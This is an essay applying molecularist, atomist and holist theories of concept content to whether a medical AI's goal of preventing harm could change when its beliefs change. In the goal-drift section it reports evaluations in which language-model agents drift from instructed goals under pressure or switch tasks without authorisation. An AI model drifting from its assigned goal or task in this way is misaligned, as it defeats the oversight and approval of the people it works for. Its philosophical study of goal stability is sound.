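# Molecularism and the stability of goal concepts when beliefs change

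## Goal concepts and three views of what fixes their content

Molecularism is the view in the philosophy of language and mind that a concept gets its content from a small number of the inferences a thinker makes with it, and that the thinker's other beliefs can change without changing that content. Philosophers developed the view for human words and thoughts, but it also bears on goals, because goals have content too. An agent that aims to prevent harm uses the concept of harm to think about its aim, and it keeps learning what harms people. If everything it learns slightly changes its concept of harm, then everything it learns also changes its aim, even though nobody decided to change it.

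The content of a thought is what the thought represents. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, applies the word to desires as well as beliefs. For example, if someone desires to mend their ways, the content of the desire is that they mend their ways. A goal concept is a concept that occurs in the content of an agent's goal. Philosophers often write concepts in capitals, so HARM is the concept someone uses to think about harm. Its extension is the set of things it applies to, in this case all harms.

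Suppose that a hospital runs a medical AI whose goal is to prevent harm to patients. Its goal concepts then include HARM and PATIENT. The example assumes that an AI can have a goal with content, which some philosophers doubt, but the assumption has respectable support. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats an AI's goals as the counterpart of desires and its models of the world as the counterpart of beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a representationalist account, on which to desire something is to have an internal representation with that content and the right causal powers. It concludes that many accounts of belief and desire, including this one, allow AI agents built on language models to have both.

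### Pursuit, belief and content

The medical AI may treat its patients differently next year. This could be because it pursues its goal less firmly, because its beliefs about harm have changed, or because what its goal is about has changed.

Weaker pursuit is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers who test language-model agents call it goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, defines this as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in a simulated emergency room. They told agents to put insured patients first, then pressured them to rank patients by the severity of their condition. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order in the queue, divided by the largest number possible. This score makes sense only if "insured patients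 first" means the same thing at the last step as at the first, so it cannot detect a change of content. In a stock-trading simulation from the same work, some models took over a run in which a weaker model had already drifted from the goal. A few of them appeared to identify the assigned goal correctly but still failed to act on it properly, which is a very clear case of weaker pursuit with unchanged content.

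An agent can also drop one goal and take up another. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls this task drift when the switch is unauthorized. A coding agent that sets out to fix a login bug is still on task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries. Here too, the old goal keeps its content, but the agent no longer pursues it.

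Changes of belief alter behaviour in another way. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a delivery drone with a perfectly friendly goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. With a corrected map, it would fly somewhere else in pursuit of the same goal. If the medical AI learns that drug D harms people with kidney disease, it will stop recommending the drug to them, and most people would say that it now serves its old goal better.

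A system's goal can change. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of a bank that trains a program to flag loans that borrowers will fail to repay. Later the programmers change the training feedback, so that the program loses points in proportion to the money each mistake costs the bank. If the retrained program's verdicts still concern default, it misclassifies more loans than before. But its verdicts may now concern *costly* default, in which case it makes no more mistakes than it used to. On that reading, the content changed because the programmers changed the feedback.

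Content drift is a change in what a goal is about that comes from a change of belief and not from a decision to change the goal. If it happened to the medical AI, the AI would read a good study, believe it for good reasons, and end up with a slightly different goal. That would be odder than the cases of the bank's program and the wandering coding agent, neither of which is content drift.

It can be very hard to tell from outside whether a system has a new belief or a new goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which a system reorders a commander's priorities. The system may have received better intelligence, or it may have misread what the commander wants, and the output looks the same either way. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings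 of a world-model with a goal. Richens and Everitt prove that a sufficiently competent agent's choices across many altered environments reveal its causal model of the world, but their theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it cannot be the starting point for finding out whether the goal has changed.

Looking inside the system may help, though perhaps only partly. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) located components in language models from which a simple probe can read out, in plain English, the next sub-goal in a coding task. If a similar probe on the medical AI produced "prevent harm to patients" both before and after the study, that would be good evidence that the AI had not swapped its goal for another. But it would not show whether HARM had the same content both times. Settling that requires an account of what gives a concept its content.

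### Atomism, molecularism and holism

Many such accounts start from inference. The inferential role of a concept is the part it plays in reasoning: which thoughts lead a thinker to a thought containing the concept, and which further thoughts the thinker draws from it. Block (1998), in *Holism*, distinguishes this role from a thought's other causes and effects. A depressing thought might lower someone's immunity to disease, but that effect is not an inference from the thought. The total inferential role of a concept consists of all the inferences an agent is disposed to make with it. The total role of AND has an obvious core, since anyone who accepts "p and q" will infer p and infer q, and anyone who accepts both p and q will infer "p and q". The total role of HARM is much broader, because it includes whatever the medical AI believes about doses, falls, infections and waiting times.

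A constitutive inference is one that an agent must be disposed to make in order to have a given concept. The core of a concept is the set of its constitutive inferences. Atomists, molecularists and holists disagree about how large that set is.

Atomists think a concept gets its content from a relation to the world. CAT is about cats because of some suitable causal connection with cats, whatever the thinker believes about them. Block reports that Jerry Fodor, the best-known atomist, was willing to allow for minds with a single belief. The chief difficulty for atomists is explaining error. People sometimes mistake a small dog for a cat, so small dogs also cause CAT thoughts, and atomists have to explain why CAT is not about cats-or-small-dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) finds no agreement on the answer even among atomists. It adds that causal accounts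 suit words such as "cat" much better than words such as "big" or "unless". HARM may well be hard for them to explain too, since a broken leg and a missed diagnosis have little in common that could act on a thinker the way cats do.

Holists hold that a concept's total inferential role fixes its content, so every inference belongs to the core. The way people learn scientific theories gives this view a sensible motive. Block points out that students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, along with ways of solving problems, because these terms have no definitions in words the students already understand. If that is how these terms get their meaning, one might conclude that the whole web of belief fixes the meaning of every term. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held the strongest form of holism, on which each thought depends for its content on every other thought of its kind.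 It still matters because arguments against a limited core are liable to lead to it.

Molecularists hold that a small part of a concept's inferential role fixes its content. Block's example is the concept CHASE, whose content a molecularist might give as TRY TO CATCH. To have the concept, a thinker must be ready to infer that a dog chasing a sheep is trying to catch it, and to make the reverse inference. No other inferences are required. A farmer whose goal is to stop the dog from chasing sheep may learn that the dog does it out of boredom, or that it also chases cars. The goal stays the same because neither discovery changes the inferences between chasing and trying to catch.

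Block describes the part of the web that fixes a concept's content, on the molecularist view, as one that many different theories can share. This matters more than its being small. An agent's theories before and after a discovery differ, but if both include this core, the agent has kept its concept. Ludwig contrasts molecularism with holism in a similar way. For a molecularist, contents come in groups, but a thinker's contents need not all bear on one another.

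The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out a short argument for holism. Its first premise is that some of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning, and its second is that if some are, all are. It follows that all are. Atomists usually reject the first premise and molecularists the second. The first is hard to reject for anyone who finds it obvious that a person who cannot infer p from "p and q" does not understand "and", so for anyone with that view the dispute is about the second.

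### Why narrow content makes the question pressing

Some contents can stay the same when beliefs change because they depend partly on the thinker's surroundings. Content of this kind is called wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains it with a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750 and knows no chemistry. His exact duplicate lives on Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Oscar's thoughts about what he calls "water" are about H2O and his twin's are about XYZ, although the two are internally alike. Later chemists learned a great deal about water, but their thoughts were about the same substance as Oscar's. Wide content can also depend on how other people use a word. In an example of Tyler Burge's, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Doctors apply the word only to diseases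 of the joints, and because he defers to them, his belief is a false belief about arthritis.

Narrow content depends only on what is inside the agent, so exact duplicates always share it, even if their physical and social surroundings differ. Inferential role is one of the main candidates for what fixes narrow content, but a concept's inferential role changes whenever the agent's beliefs do. For the content to stay the same as the agent learns, something inside the agent must also stay the same. Molecularists propose that this is a core part of the concept's inferential role.

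In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, the preprint of the same encyclopedia entry, Block argues that narrow content changes all the time. Two children grow up in different communities that both use the word "grug", for beer in one and for whiskey in the other. At ten the children are internally alike, so their GRUG concepts have the same narrow content. By twelve each has picked up what any teenager in their community knows, so one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whiskey, and Block takes their narrow contents to differ by then. If the contents matched at ten and differ at twelve, at least one has changed through ordinary learning. A molecularist can defensibly deny that the contents differ at twelve, but must then argue that a child who thinks of grug as beer and a child who thinks of it as whiskey share a concept because of a common core that involves neither drink.

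Philosophers disagree about whether narrow content exists, and Fodor, once a leading advocate, later gave up the idea that psychology needs it. The main reason to want it is that behaviour seems to depend on what is inside the agent. Oscar and his twin, for example, reach for a glass in the same way. Software makes such duplicates common, since a hospital group can install identical copies of the medical AI at two sites. If doctors at the two sites use "harm" a little differently, the copies may differ in the wide content of their goals and still give the same answer to the same case. Someone who wants to predict what the AI will do therefore has reason to ask about the narrow content that the copies share.

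### The fever case

To put the three views to work, the medical AI needs some inferences and some beliefs. The ones that follow are stipulations. Let the candidates for the core of HARM be these:

- a harmed patient is worse off than they would otherwise have been;
- an act can harm only a being that can fare well or badly;
- that an act would harm someone is a reason against it.

Suppose the AI also holds two medical beliefs, that fever is harmful and that drug D harms people with kidney disease. It acts on both, and whenever a patient's temperature rises, the AI recommends something to lower it. Then the AI learns that a moderate fever often helps patients recover, so it stops treating moderate fevers as harms and recommends leaving many of them untreated.

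Has its goal changed?

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an ontological crisis as a situation in which an agent adopts a new model of the world that no longer contains the terms of its goal. The medical AI has not met such a crisis, because its model still contains patients, fevers and harms, and only its beliefs about how they are related have changed.

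An atomist can say that HARM still stands in the same relation to harms, and that the AI used to be wrong about which things are harms. A strict holist has to say that the content of HARM has changed. The AI no longer infers harm from moderate fever, so the concept's total inferential role is different, and "prevent harm to patients" now expresses a different, though very similar, goal from the one the hospital approved.

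The molecularist agrees with the atomist that the AI kept its concept of harm, but for a different reason. None of the three candidate core inferences involves fever, and the AI still makes all three. It used one of them to revise its belief. A harmed patient is worse off than they would otherwise have been, and a patient whose fever is speeding their recovery is not worse off for having it, so the fever is not harming that patient. On this view, the AI used its concept of harm to correct a belief about harm, as it should when learning in the service of a fixed goal. But the verdict depends on which inferences are in the core. If the inference from fever to harm had been one of them, the AI would have lost its concept by making the same discovery. The molecularist therefore needs a reason for including the comparison with how the patient would otherwise have fared in the core and leaving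 fever out, and Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that no such principled reason exists.

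## How a change of belief could change a goal

The short argument for holism can also be used to argue that every new belief changes an agent's goals. Devitt (1995), in *A Critique of the Case for Semantic Holism*, fits the whole case for holism into its three lines. Applied to the medical AI's concept of harm, they are:

1. Some of the inferences that the AI makes with HARM constitute the concept's content.
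2. If some of them do, all of them do.
3. So all of them do.

Devitt reports that Fodor thinks the conclusion is crazy but is as committed to line 2 as the most fervent holist, so Fodor has to reject line 1. Devitt also thinks the conclusion is crazy, but he rejects line 2 instead.

The main support for line 2 is that philosophers don't agree on how to separate the inferences that constitute content from those that don't. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, describe a slippery slope: anyone who identifies content with part of an inferential role will find it hard to avoid including the whole role. Block calls this kind of argument fallacious as it stands. The lack of a principled line between bald men and other men doesn't show that all men are bald, and HARM could likewise have some constitutive inferences without a sharp line between them and the rest. He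 still thinks the argument has some force, because a molecularist who picks out the constitutive inferences as the analytic ones relies on a distinction that many philosophers reject. We can assume for now that the molecularist loses this dispute and that line 2 is true.

### How the change spreads

A single inference usually involves several concepts. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, points out that people infer whole sentences from whole sentences, so a word's inferential role has to come from the roles of all the sentences that contain it. His example is the inference from "this is a rattling snake" to "this is dangerous", which is part of the inferential roles of "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". If all inferences count towards meaning, a person who stops making this one changes what they mean by all three words.

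The fever case works in the same way. Before the medical AI makes its discovery, it infers "this patient is being harmed" from "this patient has a moderate fever". When it stops drawing this inference, the roles of FEVER, HARM and PATIENT change. HARM and PATIENT occur in its goal, "prevent harm to patients", so the goal has changed in two places.

The change then spreads to inferences that the AI still makes. Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, explains this step with two people, Peter and Roger. Peter infers "this tends to like cheese" from "this is a dog", and Roger doesn't, so on the holist's view they mean different things by "dog". Both infer "this is not a dog" from "this is a building", but their conclusions differ in meaning, so these are different inferences and they must mean different things by "building" too. Similarly, the medical AI still infers that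 a patient with kidney disease who takes drug D will suffer harm. Since HARM has changed, this is now a different inference, and the AI's concepts of kidney disease and drug D change with it.

This has no obvious stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a chain from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia", and adds that negative inferences, such as the one from "squirrel" to "not a building", link almost any two words. Such chains also connect HARM to concepts that have nothing to do with medicine. If the AI learns that the hospital cafeteria closes early on Fridays, this changes its concept of the cafeteria and, through enough intermediate links, its goal.

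The idea that a change of belief could change a goal rests on a principle that Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, calls the "instability thesis". According to this thesis, any change in someone's attitude to a sentence changes the meanings of its terms and the contents of the associated beliefs.

### Ludwig's definition

Ludwig gives the strong view an exact form. Content holism, as he defines it, is true if two things hold for every kind of thought and everyone who has thoughts of that kind:

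- the person has very many thoughts of that kind, with different contents;
- the content of each of them depends in part on the content of every other.

The dependence is conceptual, which means that a thought could not be the thought it is unless the others were what they are. Let Q(t) be the set of all the thoughts a person has at time t. Ludwig infers from this dependence that if Q(t) and Q(t′) share any thought, then Q(t) = Q(t′). So someone who gains or loses even one thought between the two times keeps none of them. For example, a person who believes that p cannot come to believe that q and still believe that p.

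The definition links thoughts of the same kind. If the kinds are belief and desire, it links beliefs to other beliefs and desires to other desires. The argument then also needs the premise that the AI uses the same concept of harm in its beliefs and in its goal. This premise is hard to deny, because if HARM changed in the beliefs but not in the goal, the AI's beliefs about harm would no longer bear on its aim of preventing harm. Ludwig also mentions broader kinds, such as propositional attitudes, which include both beliefs and desires. On that version, a new belief changes the AI's goal directly.

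Ludwig separates his definition from the one that Fodor and Lepore officially give in their book on holism. They call a property holistic if nothing can have it unless lots of other things have it too. Ludwig thinks this is too weak, because it sets a minimum number of thoughts without making any of them depend on what the others are about. An AI might need ten thousand beliefs in order to have any beliefs at all. It could still replace them one at a time and keep its goal throughout. An argument that no agent can have HARM without having many other concepts is therefore no evidence of content drift. (Ludwig notes that Fodor and Lepore recognise the weakness later in their book.)

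Ludwig also argues that content holism contradicts itself. Ordinarily, two beliefs are distinct only if someone could have one without the other. For example, someone can believe that a thing is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe. But if changing one belief replaces all of a person's beliefs, nobody could keep one of their beliefs while lacking another. By that test, each person has just one belief, though content holism by definition requires very many. Ludwig extends the argument to desires. So if the medical AI had a second goal of keeping accurate records, a content holist could not count it as separate from the goal of preventing harm.

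A holist might instead try to count beliefs as nodes in a network, telling the nodes apart without reference to their contents. Ludwig doubts that anyone can do this. But even if he is right, a weaker view could escape the contradiction and still imply that goals drift a great deal. Suppose that HARM depended on most of the AI's medical beliefs and none of its beliefs about the cafeteria. The AI could then have many separate beliefs, and the fever discovery might still change its goal.

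### What an agent with a goal would lose

Fodor and Lepore list among the consequences of holism that nobody can ever change their mind and that no two time slices of a person mean the same thing by what they say. Most such objections concern people who disagree with each other or with their past selves, but they can be restated for an agent pursuing a goal.

If a change of belief changes the content of a goal concept, the agent cannot change its mind about how to reach the same goal. Suppose a medical AI used to accept that lowering a moderate fever prevents harm, and now rejects this. To have changed its mind, it must reject the same proposition it used to accept. But if its concept HARM has a new content, the proposition it now rejects is a different one. Nor has the AI found a better way to pursue its old goal, because it no longer has that goal.

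If holism is true, the AI's reasoning about means and ends would also go wrong. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, set out the usual pattern. If an agent wants P, believes that P won't come about unless Q does, and believes it can bring about Q, then other things being equal it tries to bring about Q. This works only if P has the same content in the desire and in the belief. An AI that wants to keep a patient from harm might read her kidney results and conclude for the first time that drug D would harm her. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that a new conclusion is a new belief, so for the holist its terms no longer mean what they meant in the premises. The AI's plan would then prevent something other than what it set out to prevent. It could recheck the reasoning afterwards and find it valid, because every step would by then contain the new concept, but the concept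 would change again with each further new conclusion.

Block offers holists a partial answer. Psychology can have laws about goals in general, even if no two agents ever have the same goal. One such law is that anyone who wants a goal, and believes that an action is required for it, will try to perform that action. This answer would help explain what the AI does at a given moment. But the hospital wants to know about one particular goal over several years, and Block concedes that any particular holistic state will exist only rarely and briefly. He compares such states to the total configuration of a computer, including the contents of every cell on its hard disk.

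This would leave the hospital with no way to test whether the AI had kept its goal. By Ludwig's result, the goal is the same at two times only if all the AI's thoughts are the same at both. An AI that had learned anything between the tests would fail, and so would one that just remembered the first test. The test also couldn't distinguish an AI that had learned about fevers from one that had come to care about the hospital's income, since a strict holist has to say that both have new goals. Nor could the AI ever have had the goal that the hospital approved, because Ludwig's definition implies that two thinkers can share a thought only if they share all their thoughts, and no doctor thinks everything that the AI thinks.

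I take these results as strong evidence that something in the argument is wrong.

 

Most people also find it obvious that beliefs can change while meanings stay the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, learning that the Seattle Zoo has four elephants does not change what someone means by "elephant".

### Dependence without instability

Jackman thinks it is a mistake to infer instability from dependence. A student's final grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but one more mark on a quiz usually doesn't change the grade. The function from marks to grades is many-to-one, because many sets of marks yield the same grade. If the function from beliefs to contents is also many-to-one, then the content of HARM can depend on all of an agent's beliefs and still stay the same through most changes in them. Jackman calls this moderate holism. Only radical holism, on which the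 function is one-to-one, implies the instability thesis.

Devitt's three lines are ambiguous because saying that inferences "constitute" content may mean that they determine a concept's content or that the content is the set of inferences. Jackman argues that Fodor and Lepore conflate such claims. If content is the set of inferences, losing one inference changes it, but if the inferences only determine the content, line 3 can be true without the content changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that refuting atomism and molecularism is not enough to establish the one-to-one assumption. Establishing it probably requires a substantial theory of how use determines meaning.

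Jackman's own example of a many-to-one function comes from the philosopher N. L. Wilson's principle of charity, on which a speaker's words refer to whatever makes the most of their beliefs true. Jackman gives more weight to beliefs that are more entrenched (harder to give up). If someone starts to believe that elephants are afraid of mice, elephants still fit their set of beliefs better than anything else does.

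A toy calculation shows how this could work for fever. Suppose that HARM might refer to a narrow set, containing everything that leaves a patient worse off, or to a wide set that also contains every moderate fever. Let the belief that harmed patients are worse off have a weight of 9, and the belief that moderate fevers are harmful a weight of 2. The narrow set makes only the first belief true, so it scores 9. The wide set includes fevers that help patients, which makes the first belief false and leaves only the second true, so it scores 2. HARM therefore refers to the narrow set. After the discovery, the AI drops its belief about fevers, and the narrow set still scores higher, by 9 to 0. HARM has referred to the same things throughout, and the AI used to be wrong about fever. A molecularist would agree, but this account reaches that conclusion without a core, since every belief about harm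 carries some weight.

With different numbers, giving up two beliefs could change the goal. If the AI began with six beliefs about the harmfulness of different kinds of moderate fever, each with a weight of 2, the wide set would outweigh the narrow set by 12 to 9. If the AI gave up one of these beliefs, the wide set would still outweigh the narrow one, by 10 to 9. If it gave up another, the narrow set would outweigh the wide one by 9 to 8, and the goal would be about something else. Jackman accepts that a few changes of belief can occasionally have this effect, though he expects it to be rare. The goal would then drift in occasional jumps, and a discovery that caused a jump might look just like the previous one, which left the goal unchanged.

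Jackman also concedes that his reply works better for theories on which the outside world helps to fix content, as it does when content is a matter of reference. Theories that identify content with something inside the agent are more likely to make it unstable. Even these theories can take a many-to-one approach, which Block credits to the philosopher David Lewis. If three inferences A, B and C seem closely connected with a concept, Lewis suggests defining the concept by any two of them: A and B, or A and C, or B and C. An agent could then drop one inference and keep the concept. Block notes that more than one thing might fit such a loose definition. Another problem is how to choose the inferences on the list. If the list contains all the AI's current inferences, and someone updates it after each discovery, the AI could eventually replace every inference without ever counting as having changed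 its concept. If the list stays fixed, someone has to justify choosing those inferences.

Another argument for drift doesn't depend on Devitt's three lines. In *An Argument for Holism*, Block (1995) uses a fuller version of the story of the two children and the word "grug" to try to show that their concepts differ at twelve, which a molecularist might deny. By that age each child also knows the other community's dialect. The child from the beer community therefore has two GRUG concepts, one for beer and one for whiskey, and he keeps them apart as anyone keeps CAT and DOG apart, so they differ in narrow content. His whiskey concept matches the other child's home concept, since the two children believe almost exactly the same things about whiskey. Their home concepts therefore differ from each other, and the symmetry of the case suggests that both have changed since the children were ten.

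Block's conclusion is milder than Ludwig's version of holism, because it covers only substantial changes in the beliefs associated with a word. A new belief about the cafeteria's hours would not affect HARM, but the discovery about fever might. The philosopher Hartry Field, whom Block credits with a similar argument, disputes one of the premises. He denies that sameness of content within one mind at one time is the same relation as sameness between two minds. Block concludes that if there is only one kind of narrow content, it is holistic, and that if there are several, holism may be true but is less troubling. For the medical AI, Field's distinction would at least protect reasoning at a single moment. Its desire to prevent harm and its belief about what prevents harm could share a content today, whatever the right account of sameness over a year is.

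### How much drift would matter

Many holists accept that contents change but reply that they stay similar. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) measures this similarity in language models by nearness in vector space. Fodor and Lepore object that things are similar only in some respect, and that similar contents need not have the same extension. Imitation diamonds resemble diamonds, but people who want a diamond don't want an imitation. Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity presupposes the shared contents it was meant to replace. A strict holist can't say that the AI's old and new concepts of harm are similar because it kept most of its beliefs about harm, since strict holism implies that it kept none of them. Jackman answers that beliefs can be matched by their truth conditions, which helps only if those conditions are already stable. Other holists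 appeal to context. Akeel Bilgrami counts only the beliefs that are relevant to the situation, so two people with very different beliefs about sugar can mean the same thing when one offers it to the other with coffee. The AI could likewise keep the same local concept of harm when it prescribes drug D. But when the patient has a fever, the belief that changed is one of the relevant ones, so the appeal to context doesn't help in the case that raised the problem.

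A more promising reply is that drift may not matter if the extension stays the same. Suppose the narrow content of HARM changes with every discovery, but the concept still applies to exactly the same things in both actual and possible cases. The same outcomes would then satisfy the goal before and after each discovery, so a hospital that approved the goal because of those outcomes would have little reason to mind the change.

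But a stable extension doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the AI acts on its inferences. Suppose it comes to believe that nobody can harm a sedated patient. If HARM still applies to injuries under sedation, the AI has made a mistake about its own goal, and it has a reason to welcome evidence that would correct it. If HARM no longer applies to them, the AI has made no mistake by the standard of its new goal, and the same evidence gives it no reason to change its behaviour. Both versions of the AI would treat sedated patients carelessly, but on a ward without sedated patients they might behave exactly as before, so unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the goal hasn't changed.

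Fodor and Lepore raise a related question about theories that divide content into an inferential role and a reference. They ask what keeps the two together, and why something could not have the same narrow meaning as "water" but refer to the number four. Anyone who holds that the inferences involved in a goal may all change while the extension stays fixed has to answer this. Molecularists can answer that a few inferences stay in place and help to settle what the concept applies to, but they still have to say which ones.

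## The argument that no partial set of inferences can be defended

The traditional way to identify a concept's core inferences is to pick the analytic ones, which are valid by virtue of meaning and logic alone. A molecularist could hold that inferring "this patient is worse off than they would otherwise have been" from "drug D harmed this patient" just spells out what "harm" means, whereas inferring harm from moderate fever depends on medical facts. The medical AI could then give up its belief about fever and keep its goal. Fodor and Lepore think this answer is probably unavailable, because they suspect that the American philosopher W. V. Quine was right to reject the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths.

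### Quine's circle

The idea of an analytic truth goes back to Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, Kant called a judgment analytic if the concept of its subject covertly contains its predicate. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, objects that containment is only a metaphor. He takes Kant to have meant that analytic statements are true because of their meanings, whatever the facts are, and distinguishes two kinds. "No unmarried man is married" is a logical truth, which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married", provided that "no" and "un-" keep their meanings. "No bachelor is married" becomes a logical truth once we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Quine objects mainly to the second kind, because it relies on synonymy, which he thinks nobody can explain without already using the notion of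 analyticity.

Dictionary definitions can't be what makes words synonymous, because lexicographers report which words people already use as synonyms. Quine allows an exception for new abbreviations. If a hospital introduced "H-event" as short for "fall or wrong dose", it would make the two expressions synonymous, but nobody introduced "harm" in this way.

Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping one for the other never makes a true sentence false. Quine's counterexample is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which differ in meaning but may well apply to exactly the same animals. If they do, swapping them in an ordinary description of the world would never make a true sentence false. The test works better in a language that contains the word "necessarily", because "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true and "necessarily, every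 creature with a heart has a kidney" is not. But the test gives the right results only if "necessarily" applies only to analytic truths, so anyone who understands the test must already understand analyticity.

Quine also considers artificial languages of the kind that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap designed, which have explicit rules specifying which of their statements are analytic. Such rules identify the statements to be called analytic without explaining what "analytic" means. We could pick out any number of other classes of statements, and we would still want to know why this one deserves the name. The same problem arises in designing an AI. Suppose that the hospital's specification has a page headed "Core of HARM" that lists the three candidate inferences from the fever case. A rival specification could add the inference from fever to harm under the same heading. The hospital could forbid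 the AI to give up any inference on its list, but that would not settle whether an AI that did give one up would have lost the concept of harm.

Even so, some inferences may be analytic. People often can't define a notion without using closely related ones, and the notion may still mark a real difference. But a molecularist who says only that the core contains the analytic inferences has not yet explained much.

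### Testing and revising beliefs

The verification theory of meaning would avoid this circle by defining synonymy and analyticity in terms of experience. On this theory, two statements are synonymous if the same experiences would count for and against them, and a statement is analytic if every experience confirms it. Quine replies that experience doesn't test statements one at a time. Suppose the medical AI predicts that a patient with an untreated fever will recover slowly, and she recovers quickly. The prediction relied on the belief that fever is harmful, but also on the beliefs that the thermometer was accurate and that no nurse had given her something for the fever. The AI has to give up one of these beliefs, but the result doesn't determine which. Quine concludes that experience tests only science as a whole. If he is right, single statements don't have their own sets of confirming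 experiences, so they can't be compared in the way the verification theory requires.

Quine concludes that we could keep or give up any statement if we made large enough changes elsewhere. Even the law of excluded middle (either p or not p) is open to revision, and some have proposed dropping it to simplify quantum mechanics. Most of us would give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street much more readily than a law of logic. Quine thinks this difference is one of degree and comes from our preference for disturbing our other beliefs as little as possible. The candidates for the core of HARM might then just be the beliefs about harm that the AI would be slowest to give up.

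Molecularists can resist both steps. Holism about testing doesn't imply holism about content unless the verification theory is true. A doctor can't test a claim about someone's fever without relying on a thermometer, but the claim isn't about thermometers. And people may come to reject a sentence because its meaning has changed. If everyone began to call any man who lives alone a bachelor, they would reject "no bachelor is married", but they would not have discovered that some bachelors had been married all along. Topey (2018), in *Quinean holism, analyticity, and diachronic rational norms*, agrees with the philosophers Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson that Quine's arguments can succeed only if there is no principled criterion for a change of meaning. But Topey thinks that such a criterion is hard to find, and that the holism Quine needs is too modest to dismiss as extreme.

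The missing criterion is the same one needed to identify content drift. A molecularist who could say when the AI has changed its concept of harm, and when it has only changed its beliefs about what is harmful, could also answer Quine.

### The rattling snake

Fodor and Lepore combine Quine's conclusion with the premise that language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. People can immediately understand the phrase "harm to left-handed patients" without having seen it before, and the obvious explanation is that they know the words and the grammar. Fodor and Lepore treat compositionality as non-negotiable because it explains how people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John.

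Their own example is about brown cows, but Block's rattling snake works in the same way. Suppose that someone is ready to infer three things from "this is a rattling snake":

- this is rattling;
- this is an animal;
- this is dangerous.

The grammar of "rattling snake" guarantees the inference to "rattling", and the inference to "animal" seems to come from the meaning of "snake". But the inference to "dangerous" doesn't seem to come from the meaning of either word, since someone can know what both words mean without knowing that rattling snakes are dangerous. So if the meaning of the phrase is its total inferential role, it includes something that the meanings of the words don't supply, and the language isn't compositional.

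Fodor and Lepore think the same problem arises if we measure inferential roles by probabilities, because the probabilities for the parts of a complex concept don't determine the probability for the whole. In a toy version of their argument, one person believes that there are 1,000 snakes and 1,000 rattling things, and that the only dangerous ones in either group are the 10 snakes that rattle. For this person, a snake and a rattling thing each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, but a rattling snake is certain to be. A second person agrees that there are 1,000 of each and that 10 of each are dangerous, but believes that the dangerous snakes are all silent and the dangerous rattling things are all faulty machines. This person also gives a snake and a rattling thing a 1% chance of being dangerous, but thinks a rattling snake has no chance of being dangerous.

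A molecularist can avoid this problem by leaving "dangerous" out and building meanings from analytic inferences alone, but that requires the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. Compositionality does guarantee the inference to "rattling", and even Fodor and Lepore accept that inferences of this kind are analytic. But it doesn't separate "animal" from "dangerous", since that depends on what goes into the role of "snake". A linguist might suggest that the meaning of "snake" is a combination of parts, including ANIMAL. Fodor and Lepore answer that this assumes "snake" has a definition, which Quine's arguments put in doubt. The same problem arises for HARM. The inferences from harm to being worse off and from fever to harm both depend on the word "harm" and not on grammar, so compositionality gives no reason to treat them differently.

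They also object that using analytic inferences to explain meaning is circular, because an analytic inference is one that the meanings of its words guarantee. In their phrase, analyticity and meaning "scrape out a living by doing one another's wash". Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, thinks this refutes only a theory that nobody should hold. In his view, a serious molecularist would pick out the core inferences by a property that doesn't mention meaning, and might then find that these inferences are the analytic ones.

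Fodor and Lepore also don't think that making analyticity a matter of degree would help. If words get their meanings from inferences that are more or less analytic, then presumably the meanings of words only more or less determine the meanings of phrases, and someone who knew every word in a new sentence would only partly understand it.

The dilemma is a problem for holists too. Their argument assumes that no principled line separates the inferences that constitute meaning from the rest. But if compositionality requires such a line and there isn't one, then inferences don't constitute meaning at all. Fodor and Lepore conclude that this argument for holism fails whether or not Quine was right. If he was right, the main option left is some form of atomism, though they don't go as far as recommending it.

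### Whether total roles are compositional

Block denies that total roles pose any problem. Since a word's role comes from the roles of all the sentences that contain it, a holist will naturally include the inference from "this is a snake" to "this is dangerous if it is rattling" in the role of "snake". The role of "rattling snake" then does follow from the roles of its parts.

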